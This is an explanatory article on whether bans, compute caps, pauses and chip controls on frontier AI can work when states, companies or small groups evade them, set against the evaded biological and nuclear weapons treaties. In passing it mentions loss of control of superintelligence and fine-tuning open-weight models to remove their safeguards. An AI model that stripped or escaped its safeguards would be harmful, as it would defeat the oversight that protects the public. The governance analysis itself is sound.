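# Can restrictions on AI development work if rogue actors evade them? Bans, testing rules, shutdown requirements and public funding

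## What restricting AI development means, and who could evade it

A restriction on AI development is any rule that forbids, caps or pauses the development of some kind of AI. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or its possible successor, superintelligence, which would substantially surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters of restrictions fear that developers will lose control of such systems, that malicious people will misuse them, or that rivalry over them will end in war. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe these dangers in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt.

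The standing objection to restrictions on AI development is that they bind only those who obey them. A rogue actor is a state, company or group that keeps developing what a restriction forbids, either where the restriction doesn't apply or secretly where it does. According to the objection, if there are enough rogue actors, law-abiding developers give up a technology without preventing the danger.

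No government had enacted a ban on superintelligence by late 2026, so the argument is still mostly about proposals. In November, two companion bills to ban it were in committee in the US Congress (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The British government had said in September that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

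### Forms a restriction can take

A ban forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system, and the hard part is defining that kind. The US bills would cover a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A British private member's bill covers any AI capable of serious damage to the country's security, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. An inspector could apply either test with confidence only to a finished system, and by then a banned system would already exist.

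For that reason, many proposals cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule can be a ban or a set of extra duties, such as those the EU's AI Act places on developers of models above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A pause is a temporary restriction, though it may last a long time. The US bills would pause work on models above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its safety rules in place. Barnett and Scher favour a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades.

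Hardware controls limit who can get AI chips or what the owners may do with them. US export controls on advanced chips are the main existing example. A seller can refuse a buyer who never agreed to any rule, so hardware controls can restrict people whom a ban or a pause cannot.

Serious plans combine these forms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states forbid training above a threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete. It adds that a government wanting only to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same measures.

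### What it takes to train a frontier model

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. Compute depends on chips and the electricity to run them. Data is the text, code and images a model learns from. Algorithms are training methods developed by skilled people, few of whom can currently advance the frontier.

Chips are the easiest of these to police because so few companies can make them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports that TSMC manufactures nearly the entire world supply. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Each chip draws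 around 1,000 watts at full load, so a large installation also needs a large power supply, which is hard to disguise. Data and algorithms have no such bottleneck, because anyone can copy a file and researchers who move abroad take their methods with them.

A worked example shows what the compute figures mean. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations per second, and analysts often use it as a unit: an H100-equivalent is computing power equal to one such chip. Suppose a group runs 1,000 of them for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that the group gets 40% of the theoretical speed. Then

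1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips would cost about $34 million, not counting buildings, networking and cooling. They would draw roughly a megawatt. Many companies and practically every state could buy and power them.

It is also far from the frontier. The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. The table compares the example with Grok 4 and two older models from Epoch AI's list of large training runs. The last column is simple division and ignores that nobody would keep the same chips running for decades.

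| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worked example | 3 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| Threshold in the EU AI Act and the US bills | 10^25 | about 290 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 20 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 3 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | about 40 years |

Most of these figures are outside estimates, because developers seldom publish their compute. Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also notes that the usual measure covers only the final training run. A cap written in those terms would not limit the experiments that come before it.

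Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model with the few needed to run it. A restriction is therefore most likely to work before training, while the forbidden project still needs many chips in one place or closely connected.

### Who the rogue actors might be

Some states would never join, and these could include the largest AI developers as well as small, hostile governments. President Trump, for example, has resisted calls for more oversight of AI even at home. How dangerous an outsider is depends partly on what it can build alone. China offers a rough measure, since Huawei makes AI chips through a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing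 capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Other states would join an agreement and cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists both countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside member countries as threats to its success. Barnett describes how governments might start cheating before a treaty took effect, by stockpiling chips in expectation of the ban. A government may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres to protect ordinary secrets, and its rivals then cannot tell whether it is hiding a violation.

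Companies could evade restrictions, mainly national ones, by moving work to other countries. A developer forbidden to train a model in one country might move its staff to another, or keep them where they are and rent computing power abroad. Barnett raises the same problem for individual researchers, whom a regime might track through regular interviews. Interviews stop working once the researchers live in a state that will not cooperate. It helps somewhat that there are few top researchers, because rivals would probably notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

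The remaining case is small groups, which can build on models that others have paid to train. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. A group that starts from such a model can skip the expensive initial training and only do fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. For the open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B, 1% would occupy the 1,000 chips of the worked example for about 11 days. Fine-tuning will not let a small group produce a model more capable than the most advanced ones, but it may let the group remove a model's safeguards or adapt it to a harmful use. A cap on new training runs does not affect models already in circulation.

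### Ways around a restriction

The simplest way for a state to evade an agreement restricting AI is not to sign it. The state can then train any AI system without breaking a commitment, and other states can respond only with persuasion, sanctions, supply controls or force.

Members that cheat can evade the rules by hiding their projects, as can private groups in countries that enforce them. Smaller projects are easier to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other building and employs few people who might talk. By their count, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips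 already have no known owner.

An evader that cannot buy chips directly may get them from a middleman who buys them legally in a third country and sends them on. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

Copying an existing model avoids most of the hardware problem. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and stolen weights from a closed model would be a similar size. A developer who can't get the weights can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to get comparable capability while staying under a compute threshold.

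The last route is to reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and the estimates that Barnett collects run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Training Grok 4 took about 160 times as much compute as the worked example. 1,000 H100s could match it in a 90-day run after about four and a half years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, or after about 15 months if it fell 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

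Small actors may not gain at these rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save little at 10^24. The GPT-5 example fits both readings, since OpenAI is among the world's largest users of compute. If the finding holds up, 15 months is much too short an estimate for a hidden cluster, and even four and a half years may be too short.

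Capping compute would not by itself stop AI methods from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Some plans therefore also restrict research, though policing research is more intrusive than policing a warehouse full of chips.

### Two claims in one objection

People often argue that rogue actors could evade a restriction on AI development and then conclude that evasion would make it worthless, which is a separate claim.

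Hardly anyone disputes that evasion is possible. The text accompanying the draft treaty says it is hard to predict how well the measures against outsiders and covert projects would work. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, spends most of his paper on how they could lose it.

Evasion alone doesn't show that a restriction is worthless. How far the evader gets matters, because breaking a rule is easier than reaching the capability the rule exists to prevent. The 1,000-chip cluster could cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months with only a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The number of evaders matters too. Barnett thinks a few states that refuse to comply "might be manageable" through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware in those states could make the regime unworkable. A restriction that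 only delays a capability can also be useful, provided that somebody uses the time to make the technology safer.

A restriction might be worse than no restriction if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. A leader that stops is also easier to catch. A state with 7% of the leader's computing capacity, as at Horinger, stays behind while the leader keeps growing fivefold a year. Once the leader stops, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would close the gap in about two and a half years, if the state could obtain that gain at its own scale.

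How well a restriction works when some actors evade it also depends on the kind of harm. If damage grows with the number of violators, a rule that most actors obey prevents most of the damage. Superintelligence may be different, because its critics fear that a single uncontrolled system would be enough to cause the harm. Barnett's point about copies adds to the problem. Once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove to the others that it has deleted every copy, and containing the model would require monitoring even small computing clusters. For this kind of danger, the benefit of a restriction that some actors evade is delay, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what must be given up to get it. Past restrictions can provide some evidence on both, if one asks how far the evaders got, how long it took them, and what they would probably have done without the rule.

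People who doubt that a ban could hold have proposed three substitutes. Shared rules for building and testing AI would let development continue but require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and submit to outside checks. Mandatory shutdown controls would ensure that developers can stop a model that misbehaves. Governments could also fund safe and beneficial AI rather than military systems, so that protective technology advances faster than dangerous technology. Rogue actors could undermine these measures too, since a developer in hiding will not submit its model for testing, and the original developer cannot shut down a stolen copy. Public funding depends less on compliance, but it does not stop rogue actors from continuing their work.

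## An early argument against a ban: Bill Joy's proposal and John McGinnis's reply

In an April 2000 article in Wired magazine, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up some kinds of research altogether. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and under robotics he included machines more intelligent than people. He thought these technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge, and that some of their products would be able to copy themselves.

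Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Joy said such weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue nations and terrorists could then easily copy them. By this reasoning, a leading country that stops may leave rogue actors with nothing to copy. The usual objection to bans assumes instead that rogue actors can develop the technology by themselves.

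Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. It would need a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, and companies would have to let inspectors see commercial secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, under which they would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction and would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

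### The case against relinquishment

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, answered Joy ten years later in *Accelerating AI*. He considered whether governments should restrict research towards strong AI, by which he meant machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He found such machines plausible, and expected computer hardware to match the human brain between 2025 and 2030 if it kept improving at the usual rate. But he believed governments could not restrict the research without "empowering the worst nations on earth".

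McGinnis began by arguing that states have always looked to new technology for an edge in war, and that computing had become essential to national defence. The number of American Predator drones in use, for example, rose from 10 in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. He concluded that states were unlikely to give up AI on their own.

McGinnis thought the whole world would lose if the United States gave up developing AI. In his view, the United States keeps the global peace because it gains more than other countries from the prosperity that peace brings. If it stopped developing AI, rogue nations would have a greater incentive to do so, presumably because they could then hope to overtake the strongest military power.

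The remaining option is a global agreement, which McGinnis expected to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. He wrote that rogue nations such as Iran and North Korea gain strength and prestige from nuclear weapons, and that international institutions cannot verify that nobody is making them. He thought a ban on AI would be even harder to verify. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and needs a lot of infrastructure and money, while researchers might reach strong AI by many routes, some still undiscovered, and could do the work "in a garage" or on a college's budget. For the same reason, a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, who could make a lot of money from the results.

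McGinnis treated the oath as Joy's main idea for enforcing relinquishment, and he gave four reasons it would fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they didn't share Joy's expectations. Governments that wanted AI for defence would not let their scientists keep it. Industry would pay scientists well to ignore it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply would struggle to, since it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run. These are good reasons to doubt that an oath would work by itself, but Joy had proposed his as an addition to inspections.

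### Grants for friendly AI

McGinnis wanted the US government to support friendly AI rather than impose a ban. He defined friendly AI as AI that will not use its autonomy to become a danger to mankind. He thought developers could probably build it, because AI does not evolve biologically and so need not share the human urge to take power. He acknowledged that such an urge might emerge, for instance if developers improved their systems by making different versions fight one another. He thought the greatest problem was AI that was indifferent to human welfare, and that programmers could correct this by making it weigh human values.

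McGinnis did not think officials knew enough to write requirements for friendly AI, or to define it clearly enough to offer a prize for it. He therefore proposed funding research in the way the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, does. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and expand if it produced results. If friendly AI then kept a head start in computing power, people could use it to find defences against more dangerous kinds.

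That last step depends on the funded researchers staying ahead of rogue actors. Grants do not slow anyone else down. Because the panels would favour projects that advance AI, rogue actors could learn from whatever the researchers published.

McGinnis recommended that governments fund friendly AI while continuing to develop and deploy computerised weapons. He argued that robots are less vulnerable than soldiers to chemical and biological weapons, and that an army that risks only machines can more easily use non-lethal force. He also saw it as a benefit that robotic weapons favour rich countries, particularly the United States.

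### The premises in 2026

The premise that AI can be developed in a garage has held up worst. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, treats chips, data centres and electricity as a frontier lab's main input. The 1,000-chip cluster described earlier would need about 40 years to repeat the training run of Grok 4. McGinnis contrasted AI with nuclear weapons because a bomb needs infrastructure that outsiders can look for, but frontier training now needs such infrastructure too.

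A weaker version of McGinnis's premise still holds. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, if algorithms kept improving, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring the chips in data centres would no longer be enough. Such monitoring would also be insufficient once someone had built a dangerous model that small clusters could run, though Barnett does not consider any existing system catastrophically dangerous. McGinnis may therefore have described a later stage of the technology.

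His premise about military incentives has held up much better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how American politicians and executives came to see AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Others expect countermeasures or espionage to cancel any such advantage. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

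However, military incentives do not rule out every restriction. A ban on superintelligence would leave states free to build drones and other specialised military systems. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have little military reason to build one. The incentive to build one is strongest for governments that want a decisive advantage and think they could control it.

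The evidence is mixed on whether restraint by one party encourages others to race. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs together, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar question with 338 people, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback.

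The data did not support the researchers' predictions that the size of the risk and the players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If states behaved like this, restraint by the leader would make its rivals less inclined to take risks, contrary to what McGinnis expected. But players risked a setback only to themselves, and winning gave them no power to dominate their opponent.

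*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses in AI development and finds that two countries both gain if they pause together, whereas a country that pauses alone is exposed to foreign progress. In the model, an agreement holds only as long as each country could still respond in time if the other secretly advanced. The time available to respond can shrink during the pause, because computing power keeps growing and a cheating country could use it to move ahead faster. The model's checks consist of counting chips and auditing data centres, so they would be useless if AI could be developed in a garage.

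A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the rules that forbid states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, on which some members have cheated. McGinnis compares it with nuclear disarmament, but that means destroying weapons that states already have, and nobody has superintelligence yet.

Scientists have lost some of their reluctance to take an oath. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. But they did not promise to stop work or even call for a pause, and they argued that no company or country can slow development alone. McGinnis's other reasons would lead us to expect this. His point about unpredictable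 discoveries is now weaker, at least for people who work on the largest training runs, since they must know that they are advancing AI.

### When a leaky ban still lowers the risk

Whether a ban would make the world more dangerous, as McGinnis claimed, depends on how likely evaders are to succeed and how much more dangerous they are than the developers who obey. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

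Suppose that without a ban careful developers would build superintelligence and cause a catastrophe with probability c. Under a ban they stop, but there is a probability q that an evader builds it anyway. The evader's system would cause a catastrophe with probability e. The risk is then c without the ban and q × e with it, so the ban lowers the risk when

q × e < c, or q < c/e.

If the risk is 10% without a ban (c) and 40% when evaders succeed despite one (e), the ban lowers the risk as long as the evaders' chance of success (q) is below 25%. With a 10% chance of success, the risk under the ban is 4%. With a 50% chance, it is 20%, twice the risk without a ban.

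The result is just as sensitive to how safe the careful developers are. If c were only 2%, the ban would have to keep q below 5%. McGinnis believed that developers could probably make AI friendly, which implies a low c, while Joy thought people could easily lose control of it. They would therefore have disagreed about a ban even if they had agreed on how many people would evade it. Joy would probably also have argued for a low q, since evaders would have less to copy if careful developers stopped.

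The illustration leaves out the benefits of AI that a ban would prevent. McGinnis hoped that AI would help people predict natural disasters and assess the dangers of other new technologies, and a ban that barely lowered the risk might not be worth losing those benefits. The illustration also leaves out the value of delay. If the ban delayed evaders by ten years, safety methods might improve in the meantime, and e might fall if the evaders used them.

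The calculation also assumes that evaders build superintelligence only if there is a ban, but some of them would have built it anyway. Suppose there is a 15% chance that they would do so without a ban, and that this adds to the danger only if the careful developers have not already caused a catastrophe. The risk without a ban becomes 10% + (90% × 15% × 40%) = 15.4%, and the break-even value of q rises from 25% to 38.5%. McGinnis would reply that friendly AI could stop the evaders. If it did so reliably, the break-even value would return to 25%.

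### The number of competitors

Developers may cut corners when they have to compete, which would make their systems more dangerous than the fixed level assumed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

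A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth safety × enmity to it. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

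safety × enmity / µ = 1/n, so safety = µ / (n × enmity).

The probability of disaster is 1 minus that safety level, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. When µ and enmity are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Similar formulas cover the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A higher µ means that skill matters more in the race relative to corner-cutting.

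| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

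The model gives some support to a partly effective ban, since going from five competitors to two evaders usually lowers the risk. But the two evaders might be hostile states, with more enmity between them than five rival companies would have. With µ at 1 and everyone's capability known, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 67% risk, the same as five teams with an enmity of 0.5. The model also assumes that all teams have the same attitude to safety, while a ban would remove the most careful teams first. A single remaining evader would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no competitor to beat, unless it was hurrying to finish before inspectors found it.

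Inspections could increase the risk, because inspectors would reveal some information about the teams' capabilities. When µ is 6, the risk is highest if all teams know one another's capabilities. Secrecy is not an easy solution, because it makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. His main scenario has three labs and starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the labs compete, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. A common rule set in their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from another group's scenario, so his results show how much competition could matter but are not a forecast. His rule also binds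 every lab in the model, and rogue actors would break that condition.

### Narrower bans, or none

Some people accept part of Joy's argument but would ban much less. One is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology, who replied to Joy within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared many of Joy's fears but thought that abandoning whole fields would push them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous knowledge. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnology researchers, for example, would continue their work but not build devices able to reproduce in the natural environment. Any device that could copy itself would have to fetch the instructions for doing so from a secure central server.

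This works when researchers can separate the dangerous feature from the rest of the technology. That is easier with self-replicating devices than with general-purpose AI, because the same training may make a model better at both medicine and cyberattacks. Kurzweil's warning about work going underground applies less to frontier training than to nanotechnology, since an underground developer would still need a large data centre.

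Kurzweil kept to his position in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he had not signed because he found the criterion too vague to be practical and expected those who agreed to a pause to fall far behind companies or nations that did not. A compute threshold would make the criterion precise, because developers can count operations, but it would not keep those who pause from falling behind.

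Thierer (2023) made a broader version of the objection in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He called bans and pauses largely futile because most nations would not agree to them while their adversaries were advancing. He also thought that strict enforcement could create its own dangers, such as mass surveillance or hostility between states. Instead, he recommended constant communication between governments and developers, and "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms. Meanwhile, he thought the United States should match the capabilities of its adversaries and rogue groups. R Street continued to favour rapid innovation in *Winning the AI Future* (2025).

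Thierer calls bans futile mainly because states will refuse to join, whereas McGinnis also stressed that nobody could catch cheats. Chip counts and data-centre audits may help detect cheating, but they cannot make a state sign. A government that refuses might change its mind if its rivals offered to stop too. Thierer's recommended policy makes such an offer less likely, because a Chinese official could use the same reasoning to insist on matching whatever the United States builds.

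## Two arms treaties that were evaded: biological and nuclear weapons

Two Cold War treaties show how well a ban works when some members cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Only the nuclear treaty came with inspections.

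### The Soviet programme under the biological weapons ban

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would abandon biological weapons, the decision Joy took as his model, and had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to do "essentially the opposite" and build a large programme based on new genetic engineering techniques.

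Britain drafted a treaty that banned research on biological weapons and provided for verification. The American and Soviet negotiators who settled the final text removed both provisions, according to University of Maryland (2019) lecture slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

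When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons. A year earlier it had founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical agency that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities.

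Biopreparat's managers used layers of cover stories. They told outsiders that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work was civilian. They told some of the staff that they were developing defences. Officially, only one group of staff knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, 30 of the 4,200 employees belonged to that group. Others probably guessed, since one of the programme's senior scientists later said that even a beginner could have understood what the work was for.

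Western governments had suspicions but no right to check them. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the complaints were harming the treaty.

Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas count 18 years of successful cheating.

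Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the weapons existed even after the programme was exposed. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and decreed an end to the programme, but he did not keep his promise to dismiss the officials in charge of it. British and American experts visited some sites between 1991 and 1994. Their Soviet hosts lied to them about what they were seeing on the first visits, but later visits confirmed what the two governments believed. Russian officials then kept visitors out of the military laboratories by demanding that the two sides first agree on definitions, and by demanding access to American medical laboratories overseas. Leitenberg and Zilinskas still list what three military facilities have done since 1992 as an open question.

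Soviet scientists had tested genetically modified agents and had them ready by 1990, but the armed forces only ever stockpiled traditional ones. The forces could deliver these with cluster bombs or aircraft spray tanks, but not with intercontinental missiles.

The Soviet record partly supports Joy's view that rogue actors copy the leader. Soviet engineers adapted their small bombs almost directly from designs the US Defense Department had published, and much of the later Soviet research followed lines that American scientists had pursued before 1969. But the Soviet programme continued for two decades after the American one ended, and went beyond it.

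McGinnis's opposite claim, that restraint by the leader tempts its rivals, also has some support. The slides list the chance of a one-sided advantage among the Soviet motives, along with the ambitions of scientists who wanted money for molecular genetics. Soviet leaders may also have doubted the American restraint, because US agencies had fed them false hints of a secret American programme until 1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that these hints may have reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed, but the slides add that no Politburo document they found mentions this. The United States had also invited Soviet officials to visit its converted laboratories, but they were dismissive.

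### The protocol talks of 2001

In 1995 members of the treaty began negotiating a protocol that would add checks. The final draft combined declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations on request when one member accused another. Its supporters wanted a government considering cheating to be less sure it could hide the violation, though they didn't claim that inspectors would catch every one.

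By 24 July 2001, over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had endorsed the draft protocol as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States rejected it the next day, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to the US government release *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). Some arms-control specialists thought the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the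 treaty.

The American objection has some merit. Vaccine makers use much the same fermenters as weapons makers, so a visitor may see nothing conclusive. But Britain and the United States did learn something from the visits of the early 1990s, and Biopreparat, with nearly 50 sites, would have had to hide its weapons work through many such visits. Visits would probably have been less effective against a small programme.

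The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 members but still has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group had five negotiating days left in September to finish its report for a 2027 conference.

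### How the nuclear treaty works, and who got round it

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The main exporters of nuclear technology also coordinate limits on what they sell. They began doing so after India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

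The inspections depend on a physical bottleneck, the need for plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and bomb makers usually raise that share to around 90%, which takes a specialised plant. Inspectors can measure the material that enters and leaves such a plant and check whether any is missing.

Iraq, a member, got round this by enriching uranium where inspectors weren't looking. Before 1991 the IAEA in practice checked only the material and sites that governments declared. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb.

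The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare far more of their nuclear activities. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples from surfaces and soil, where enrichment leaves traces. The protocol is voluntary, so it works best on governments that are willing to be inspected.

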